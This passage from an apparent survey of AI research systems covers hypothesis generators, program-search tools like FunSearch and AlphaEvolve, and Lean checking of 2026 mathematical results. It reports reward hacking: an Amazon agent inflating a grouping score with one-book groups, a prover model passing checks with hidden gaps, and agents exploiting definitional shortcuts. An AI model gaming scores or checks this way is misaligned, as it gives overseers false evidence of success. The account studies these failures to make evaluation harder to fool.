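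In a separate project on liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver injury, experts selected three of the system's top-ranked hypotheses. Each concerned proteins that control how genes are used. Two of the three corresponding drugs reduced scarring in organoids, which are small laboratory-grown models of an organ, without poisoning the cells. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, adds that the study assessed 25 drugs in all. Neither account gives the success rate of the other 22, which makes the two-out-of-three result harder to interpret.

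### The gene-transfer case

Co-Scientist's best-known result involved no new experiment. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage carries its DNA in a protein shell and injects it into a cell through a tail, which usually fits only certain bacteria. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, build their own shells and spread between cells in a similar way, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. The puzzle was why the same cf-PICIs turn up in very different species.

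A laboratory at Imperial College London had already found by experiment how cf-PICIs reach more hosts, but had not published the result. Its researchers gave Co-Scientist the question with little background. After two days, the top-ranked hypothesis matched the laboratory's finding that cf-PICIs do this by interacting with the tails of many different phages.

The system ranked the matching idea first, so the researchers did not need to know the answer to pick it out of the list. However, people who knew the answer wrote the question, and a good question can rule out many wrong answers.

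Critics also objected that earlier papers contained much of the answer. The same laboratory had reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. José Penadés, one of the scientists behind the finding, replied that the pieces had been published but were scattered, and that the system had put them together. His defence is reasonable, since combining scattered results is a large part of forming hypotheses. But going from knowing that cf-PICIs take tails to proposing that they take them from many kinds of phage is a much shorter step than working out the whole mechanism. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can make such a step, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it does.

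### Robin's two rounds of experiments

Co-Scientist's agents only propose hypotheses. Robin also analyses the laboratory results and uses them to propose new ones, forming a closed loop in which people do the laboratory work. Of its three agents, Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates candidates in more depth, and Finch analyses data.

The target was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss with no effective treatment. According to Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin drew ten possible disease mechanisms from the literature and ranked them by pairwise comparison, much as Co-Scientist does. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina partly by engulfing and breaking down debris. Robin proposed that increasing this engulfing with a drug might help. This could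 be tested fairly directly by adding a drug to such cells in culture and measuring how much they take up.

In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report testing ten of the molecules that Falcon had evaluated. Finch's analysis picked out Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring which genes became more active in treated cells, and Finch found an increase in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Robin also used the first-round results to propose a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

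Thakur reports that ripasudil raised ABCA1 activity as well. This fits the idea that the gene is involved, but its activity could rise without causing the extra engulfing.

The announcement names one hit from the first round and one from the second. It omits the results for the other nine first-round molecules, the size of the second round and the controls, so it provides no success rate. According to the announcement, people chose the disease and ran the experiments, while Robin produced all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses. Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". According to a Nature Asia press release, however, both the Robin and Co-Scientist teams expect a scientist always to be in the loop.

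Outside scientists mostly questioned whether the idea was new. Tran cites a 2017 review of ROCK as a drug target for retinal diseases, and she quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Both sides can be right. The second-round step, from one ROCK inhibitor to another already used in the eye, is practical and fairly obvious.

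A later proposal from Robin was KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the daily rhythm of cells. FutureHouse says that nobody had suggested it for this disease or given it to a person, so it looks more original than the earlier proposal but is also much further from being a treatment.

### Kosmos

Robin's makers went on to build Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which searches existing data for findings instead of proposing laboratory experiments. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and some searching the literature. It summarises the results in a shared record, which its makers call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, during which Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code on average. It then produces three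 or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

To measure accuracy, the makers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. They asked scientists to check each one by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or references. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of statement:

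| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so new ideas would usually appear there. They are also the least reliable, and because the sample of 19 is small, their true accuracy rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 36% to 77%. If errors were independent, a conclusion that needs one statement of each kind would be fully correct about 41% of the time. "79% accurate" therefore does not mean that four out of five discoveries are right.

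Mitchener and colleagues also report that a run does the equivalent of months of research. One estimate, 4.1 months, assumes 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. This measures only the volume of work, and a person with the same question might reach the answer after thirty papers. The scientists who supplied the datasets estimated that reaching the same findings would take 6.1 months on average. Their estimate is more relevant, but they were guessing about work they had not done, and they came from seven groups that were collaborating with the makers.

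The paper presents seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that people had already made. In one of these, Kosmos analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded, as the original researchers had, that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. Its effect sizes for the main chemicals were almost identical to theirs, but both analyses used the same measurements, so this agreement mostly shows that Kosmos did the calculation correctly. Reaching the same interpretation is more impressive. Kosmos also argued that the brain was not making these building blocks from scratch, but its makers say the data can't settle that claim.

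### An independent test of Kosmos

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) compared each of three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation biology with the results that random genes would give. This comparison is useful because the activity of almost any set of genes will correlate with something.

**DNA repair and the p53 response.** Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation respond more strongly afterwards through p53, a protein that helps control how cells react to damage. Nusrat and Nusrat scored four cell lines on the five genes Kosmos had named. The correlation with the p53 response was −0.40, which is weak and opposite to the prediction, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong.

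They call the hypothesis refuted, but it would be more accurate to say that the data could not have supported it. Two rankings of four items will by chance agree perfectly or be exactly reversed one time in twelve, so even a perfect result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Kosmos had nevertheless presented the link as an interesting discovery.

Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, in breast cancer cells before irradiation predicts how strongly certain groups of other genes respond to the radiation. Across 16 cell lines, about a third of random genes predicted the response as well as OGT did. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well.

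Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, which seems too generous. A level of 0.39% is about one gene in 256, so if Kosmos chose CDO1 by comparing a few hundred genes in these 16 cell lines, luck alone could easily have produced a correlation this strong. The two researchers suggest that the literature also guided the choice, which would make luck less likely, but they acknowledge that they tested the hypothesis on the same data Kosmos had used. Measurements from new cell lines would show whether the correlation was due to luck.

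Kosmos produced the hypothesis that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, a score based on these genes correctly predicted which of two patients' cancer would return first 61.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene scores did as well. But 37% of random scores had a hazard ratio (how much the risk rises with each unit of the score) at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore call the result ambiguous.

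The first measure is probably fairer, because a hazard ratio per unit depends on how widely a score varies between patients. A random score that barely varies can have a large ratio and still predict little. That favours Kosmos, although the problem of reusing the same data applies here too.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate. They do show that most statements in a report can be accurate while its main claim is wrong, because checking that a correlation was computed correctly doesn't establish that it means anything.

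### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic said its language model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

These statements are compatible, since a model can help with a discovery that other people have mostly made. But if the group is right, the case is much weaker evidence that a model can find such things by itself. In the gene-transfer case, the laboratory could compare the system's answer with its own unpublished result, whereas here the group says that the model received the findings. Judging Claude's contribution would require a record of what it was told and when, and what it then added.

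Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a similar dispute in mathematics. OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow on 8 September 2026, the day after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator had posted proofs of related results. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts Buckmaster had typed into Codex, the company's coding agent. The origin of an idea doesn't affect whether a proof is valid or an enzyme works, but it matters for judging how much the machine can do without people.

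### What a confirmed hypothesis shows

A confirmed hypothesis shows that a system produced at least one idea that survived a particular test. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) applies this reasoning to Co-Scientist's leukaemia work and concludes that the evidence justifies saying that the system generated candidates supported by cell-culture experiments, in expert-guided settings. A list of successes can't show whether the system is good at finding such candidates.

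How impressive this result is depends on how often other drugs would have passed, and that figure is missing. Suppose 40% of the drugs an oncologist might reasonably try would reduce the viability of these leukaemia cells. Testing five reasonable choices would then produce three or more successes about 32% of the time, and Co-Scientist's result would be ordinary. If only 10% would work, the chance would fall below 1% and the result would be impressive. The main text of the *Nature* paper reports no matching test of drugs chosen at random or by oncologists working alone.

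Because oncologists chose which five of the 30 proposals to test, it is harder to tell how much credit the system deserves. If six of the 30 would have worked, five picked at random would include one of them on average, and the oncologists' judgement would account for most of the three successes. Their part took about three hours, according to Gottweis and colleagues, but that doesn't show how much it improved the result. The Chalmers system succeeded in three of nine tests, a lower rate, but its makers reported the predicted direction and the outcome for every test, so a reader can at least compare the score with guessing.

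In a better trial, technicians would test the system's proposals alongside drugs that oncologists chose unaided and others drawn at random from the same list, without knowing which were which. Blind ratings of ideas are cheaper, but they measure how promising an idea looks to experts. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, call the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". A large part of the reason is that biomedical experiments are slow and expensive and give only partial information. In mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a candidate immediately and at almost no cost, so it is practical to test every proposal and count the failures.

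## Programs that write and improve scientific software against a score

Several systems use cheap automatic checks to search for better programs, and they share one algorithm:

1. Take a starting program and a scoring program from the user, and store the starting program with its score.
2. Pick a program from the store.
3. Ask a language model to change it, showing the model the score and sometimes other programs too.
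4. Run the new program.
5. Score the result.
6. Add the new program to the store or discard it.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the program with the highest score.

Schmidt and Lipson's search for equations worked much like this, but it made changes at random, and random changes to ordinary code usually break it. A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so its changes more often produce code that runs, and some are good ideas. Bad changes do little harm because they score badly.

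The systems differ most in steps 2 and 6. A system that always changes the best program so far can get stuck. Every small change to that program may make it worse, while a quite different program that scores badly at first could eventually score much higher.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind. A person writes most of the program, and the language model rewrites only one short function that makes the key decision.

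Their main test was the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid come back on the other. With two coordinates, the largest set has four of the nine points. With eight, there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of the largest set. The fixed part of the program considers points one at a time, in an order set by the evolving function, and adds each one unless it would complete a line.

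FunSearch divides its stored programs into groups called islands. Every four hours it erases the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs with identical results into clusters. The probability of picking a cluster is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score. If T is 2, a cluster that scores 10 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 8. Lowering T favours high scores more strongly. Within a cluster, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs.

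FunSearch found a cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found one this large, so ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of success. But a computer can check the set exactly, so the 136 failed runs don't make the result less reliable.

FunSearch also looked for a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one by one. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On simulated problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. FunSearch's rule puts an item in a nearly full bin only when it fits tightly, which avoids leaving gaps too small to fill. The comparison slightly favors FunSearch, because it had evolved its rule on items with the same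 mix of sizes, while best fit is a general rule. On one set of standard test problems, the improvement was smaller, from 5.81% to 5.30%.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch needed about a million samples from its language model and could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of code. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It can also spend hours scoring a single program, so it runs easy tests first and drops programs that fail them.

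AlphaEvolve combines islands, which are populations of programs that evolve separately, with MAP-elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. A program can survive either because it scores well overall or because it is the best of an unusual kind. The language model receives several earlier programs with their scores and writes its change as replacements for particular lines.

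The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did this by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard search program. Google DeepMind (2025) counts 15 successive changes to the program.

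Saving one multiplication in 49 is a small improvement, but it compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, applying it at six levels saves about 12% of the multiplications. The number of multiplications for matrices with N rows grows roughly as N to the power 2.792 (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026), compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents, but these are faster only for impractically large matrices. There were also older ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but Novikov and colleagues note that they can't be used on blocks. The claim of a first improvement in 56 years is therefore correct for methods that can be used on blocks.

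Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The improvements varied widely in size. The side of the outer hexagon in a hexagon-packing problem fell from 4.000 to 3.942, while a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The problem resembles bin packing where each item has two sizes, its processor use and its memory use, since a machine with no free memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle. Google reports that the rule recovers about 0.7% of its computing resources that would otherwise go unused. The baseline is demanding, because the new rule had to improve on one that the company was already using.

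Other groups can build such systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source program matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### A tree search for scientific software

Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, applies the same algorithm to programs that analyse or predict data. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, give its exact rule for picking programs. ERA keeps every program in a tree, with each one placed below the program it was made from. It then changes the program u with the highest value of

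rank(u) + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V(u))

Here rank(u) runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring program to 1 for the highest, and n is the number of programs in the tree. V(u) is the program's visit count, which starts at one and rises by one whenever ERA adds a program anywhere below it. N is the sum of all the visit counts. The constant c determines how much the rule favours programs that ERA has rarely tried to improve, and Aygün and colleagues set it to 1.

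Suppose ERA has made program B from the starting program, and B is the best so far. ERA then tries several times to improve B, but every new version scores lower.

| Failed attempts to improve B | Value for B | Value for the best of the attempts | Picked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.139 | 1.096 | B |
| 4 | 1.108 | 1.123 | The best of the attempts |

The last row has six programs. The starting program has six visits, B has five, and the four attempts have one each, so N is 15. B's value is 1 + √15/(6 × 6), or about 1.11. The best attempt ranks second of the six, and its value is 0.8 + √15/(6 × 2), or about 1.12. After four failures, ERA therefore tries to improve the best attempt, which scores lower than B but which it has not yet tried to improve.

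The three systems compare as follows:

| System | What the model rewrites | How the system picks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | At random, favouring high scores and short programs | Working programs, until their island is erased |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a larger program | From a mix of good and unusual programs | The best of each kind, on several islands |
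| ERA | A whole program | By the formula above | Everything |

Aygün and colleagues used five language models to test whether tree search works better than asking a model for 1,000 separate programs and taking the best. Each tree search used only 128 programs. On flu forecasting, tree search lowered the error from 92.4 to 72.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 85.0 to 84.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is within the normal variation between runs. On an analysis of single-cell data, GPT-5 did slightly better without tree search. The benefit of tree search seems to depend on how well the model already does without it.

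### Single-cell data and COVID forecasts

ERA can also take research ideas, such as the summary of a published method, as instructions. Aygün and colleagues used this to improve programs that combine different laboratories' measurements of gene activity in single cells. These programs must remove differences that come from the equipment and keep those that come from the cells.

ERA produced its own versions of nine published methods, and eight of them scored higher than the originals. The best scored 14% higher than ComBat, the top method on a public leaderboard. Much of that gain came from running ComBat and then applying another method, BBKNN, to its output, an idea that appeared at attempt 429. In all, 40 of 87 ERA programs beat every method on the leaderboard. These included 29 of the 55 programs that combined two existing methods, but only one of the 12 based on ideas from Co-Scientist.

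The evidence is good because the reported scores come from separate data. ERA searched on one set of 20,000 cells, Aygün and colleagues chose between repeated searches on another 20,000, and they reported scores on six other datasets with 1.7 million cells. The 14% figure is for the program that did best on those final datasets, so it may be slightly too high, but eight wins out of nine are hard to explain by luck.

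ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States over the 2024–25 season. Its average error score was 26, against 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes from many teams' predictions. But ERA made its forecasts after the season had ended, using figures as they stood on 1 May 2025. The other teams had to use the figures available each week, which the authorities may have corrected later, so part of ERA's lead could come from cleaner data. In the paper, 14 ERA strategies also beat the CDC's forecast, but that comparison covers only three weeks.

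### Autoresearch at Amazon

In 2026 the machine learning researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a 630-line script that implements the simplest form of the algorithm. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes on one graphics processor, and keeps the change only if the score on held-out data improves. Each attempt starts from the current best version, with no separate populations ("islands") or search tree.

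*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team adapted this approach and ran it for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. The team worked on two book recommendation projects. The first placed similar books near each other so that a program could find what a customer might buy next, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours. The second sorted books into nested groups, and its experiments took under an hour.

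In the purchase project, the score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work. The agents averaged 6.18% over 11 dates, which is 1.63 times the engineers' score. The headline result of 6.90%, or 1.82 times the engineers' score, came from the best of those dates. The average gain is still large, but it is more than a fifth smaller than the headline gain. The score doesn't measure whether customers bought more books.

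A single agent reached only 4.17%. Chandran and colleagues then added a second agent to repair code before it ran, and a third to suggest a new direction when progress stalled. The scores rose after each addition, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how much each one contributed, because the agents also had more time at each stage.

Many experiments were wasted. In one run of the grouping project, 11 of 30 failed because the scoring program ran out of time. The agent also tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions said that this had failed and not to try it again.

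The grouping project also had a problem with its score, which measured how similar the books in each group were. The agent raised the score by making more and smaller groups, until many contained a single book. This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the agent could not edit the scoring program. The team added limits and further measures, but no run met all three targets at once.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of an engineer's time. This is likely too high, because it counts the time people would have needed to run the same experiments, including repeats of known failures that a person would probably have skipped.

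### Drift toward small refinements

A loop that always starts from the current best design tends to keep making small changes to it. One Amazon run tested variations of the same design in five consecutive experiments, and all the scores were within 0.008 of each other. In the purchase project, progress resumed after the third agent suggested that the problem was the input data rather than the model, and told the first agent to use information about which books people buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

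The agents sometimes strayed from the current best solution. During an unrelated experiment, one found that 83% of the books were missing from the system because they had no purchase records. Without being asked, it added a way to place them using only their text. Chandran and colleagues think the agent would have missed the gap if its instructions had not happened to include statistics about the data.

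Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, saw the same drift in an early loop for training simulated four-legged robots to cross a room full of obstacles. Their new system must write down a prediction and the result that would count against it before each experiment, and can't change either afterwards. They ran it with and without a program that stood in for a researcher's taste. Neither version drifted, and both rejected about three quarters of their hypotheses. The version without the taste program produced the best robot.

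Written predictions may well be the reason, since they give an experiment some value even when it doesn't raise the score. But both versions had them, and the early loop differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

### The best of ten noisy runs

Most machine learning scores vary from run to run because training starts from random numbers. Suppose this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If someone makes a useless change and runs it ten times, the average score will be about the same as before. But the best of the ten runs is expected to look 0.77 points better, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The same is true of ten different useless changes run once each.

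| Runs of useless changes | Expected gain of the best run (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 |

Noise can make a loop that keeps any higher score reject real improvements as well as accept useless changes. After ten useless changes, its recorded best is likely to be a lucky run, about 0.8 points too high. A real improvement of 0.3 points then has only about a one in six chance of beating it in a single run.

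The simplest remedy is to run the winner again with new random numbers and report only the new result. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so a useless change will on average show no gain. If the search has also adapted to quirks of the test data, the new run needs fresh data too. ERA's separate datasets serve this purpose.

Another remedy is to give every change the same number of runs, fixed in advance, and compare averages. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.16, and the best of ten useless changes then looks only 0.24 points better. The number has to be fixed because stopping when the average looks good also selects lucky results. Zhang and colleagues run each experiment once and repeat it twice more if it looks promising. This takes fewer runs, but if the average includes the first run, a third of that run's luck remains in it.

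The main obstacle is the time that repeated runs take. Ten runs of one experiment in Amazon's purchase project would take four to eight days. Exact scores don't have this problem, and a search that uses approximate numbers can sometimes end with an exact check. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved a program that takes about five hours to compute a limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. A separate program then recomputed the final result with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

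### Training code and the port of Bun

Some recent gains are far too large to be lucky runs. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it faster. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reports that the improved code ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

This is strong evidence that the models improved at this task, although it comes from the company that makes them. It is weaker evidence that they can speed up AI research, because the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Code that engineers have tuned for years has much less room for improvement, and AlphaEvolve's 0.7% gain in Google's data centres may be closer to what such systems can achieve with code like that.

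The largest programming case is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that language models had ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, so the models ported an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could read carefully.

A port suits these tools unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Bun had a large collection of tests that check its behaviour, so they can be run on either version. The share of tests that pass serves as a score, and a failed test points to what needs fixing. The 11 days do not include the work people did over years to build up those tests. Tests also miss some faults, and some tests are wrong.

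Sumner supervised the port and knew the old code well enough to judge problems that the tests did not cover. The case therefore shows how fast models can work when there are good tests and an expert is in charge. A laboratory with an old, untested analysis program and nobody who remembers how it works should expect a much slower port.

### Turning a question into a score

All these systems need someone to turn the scientific question into a score first. Novikov and colleagues say this rules out tasks that need manual experiments. FunSearch also needs a score that reflects partial progress. For example, it could not search for a proof scored only as "correct" or "incorrect", because the score would not show which failed attempts were closer.

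Writing the score can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the results, as the Amazon team did when it saw groups of one book.

Even a good score may not measure what a scientist wants to know. A program can forecast hospital admissions well without showing why people fall ill. Aygün and colleagues themselves distinguish better prediction from discovery, which they say requires reasoning about causes and theories. Scientists can sometimes learn by reading the winning program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result.

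Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to express in code. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade these qualities and add the grade to the score. The search then also rewards programs that exploit the model's mistakes.

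## Programs that judge code, proofs and papers

A search that tries thousands of candidates tends to find the weak points of whatever scores them, so it matters how hard the judge is to fool. Proof assistants are the hardest to fool. Software tests are also exact, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Language models that grade proofs or papers are easier to fool than either. Human reviewers, whose work the models might take over, also miss many errors.

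### What Lean checks

In Lean, both the statement and its proof are code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, from results it has already checked, or from a few basic assumptions called axioms. Many of the earlier results come from Mathlib, a large shared library. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the kernel is wrong. People can therefore believe a proof from an unsupervised model without trusting the model's reasoning.

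Lean does not check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, it accepts this theorem:

```
theorem easy (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : Nat.Prime n := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem "every natural number below zero is prime" is true but empty, because no natural number is below zero. The fault is obvious here but much harder to see in a theorem with eight technical conditions. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formal proof in kinetic theory, the study of gases and other systems of many particles, in which a statement held only because a class of functions it referred to contained nothing but the zero function. Lean accepted the proof, and a person noticed the problem.

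Ordinary notation can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without allowing for this may prove a different claim or try to prove a false one.

Such faults are common in the problem sets that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used sets and their variants, which produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases a program could certify the fault, for instance by producing a counterexample or by showing that the theorem was empty. Most of the other findings still need human review, so the number of real faults is unclear. Faults can lower scores, because no model can prove a false statement, or inflate them, because any model can prove an empty theorem.

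Somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but this takes far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter.

### Shortcuts in machine-written proofs

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the word "sorry", which tells Lean to assume the missing step. Test programs normally look for this word and reject any proof that contains it. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, on problems from a university mathematics competition. Some of its proofs compiled and passed the word search but still depended on an assumed step. The model's developers had already reported that it exploited a fault in one version of Lean, where a command that searches for useful results sometimes left a gap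 without a warning.

The remedy is to have Lean list every axiom that a proof depends on, since the placeholder appears in that list. In the setting with 128 attempts per problem and a tree search, this check rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, it rejected 11. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the tree search, and the model also produced some without it, though fewer. More attempts give a model more chances to produce a false proof that compiles.

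A proof can rely on a shortcut in a definition, and listing the proof's axioms does not expose it. If a file defines "efficient" in a way that every algorithm satisfies, a proof that some algorithm is efficient takes one line and needs no unusual axiom. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm (a large group of agents working together) in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using such a shortcut. A person or an independent program has to examine the definitions as well as the final statement to catch it.

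### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematicians had to judge an unusual number of machine-assisted results in 2026. The table gives the status of the main ones in late November.

| Result | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | July | Verified by a proof assistant within a day |
| More than 66% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line | August | Verified in Lean, and confirmed by a second proof |
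| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | September | Verified in Lean, but the formal statement is in dispute |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October | About half unverified at release |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Statement and proof certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | 20 November | No independent check yet |

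The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map of a certain kind can be reversed. A single map of that kind that sends two different points to the same place is enough to disprove it, and a computer can check both properties quickly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found such a map with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Isabelle, another proof assistant, verified the map within a day. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

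The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, called the critical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous best proven figure was about 42%.

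Gusev and Bernal Neira report that mathematicians read and condensed the argument for this August result, and that reviewers looked for specific gaps before the proof was formalized in Lean. The mathematician Youness Lamzouri then obtained the same bounds by a different method, so his proof is unlikely to share a hidden mistake with the first.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read a proof of that length. Confidence in it therefore rests almost entirely on the programs that check it.

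Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a statement, issued a day after the release, in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certify that the theorem is stated correctly and the proof is correct. They used several checkers, some written in different programming languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to affect the rest. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, because the original Lean files could in principle have contained code that interferes with the checking.

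Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran a separate check. All 175,187 files passed, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The result also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions mathematicians have proposed.

The risk that the formal statement is wrong is also unusually small here. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write his own, and the checkers confirmed that his theorem matches it exactly. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that Sutherland tested whether the proof also leads to other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

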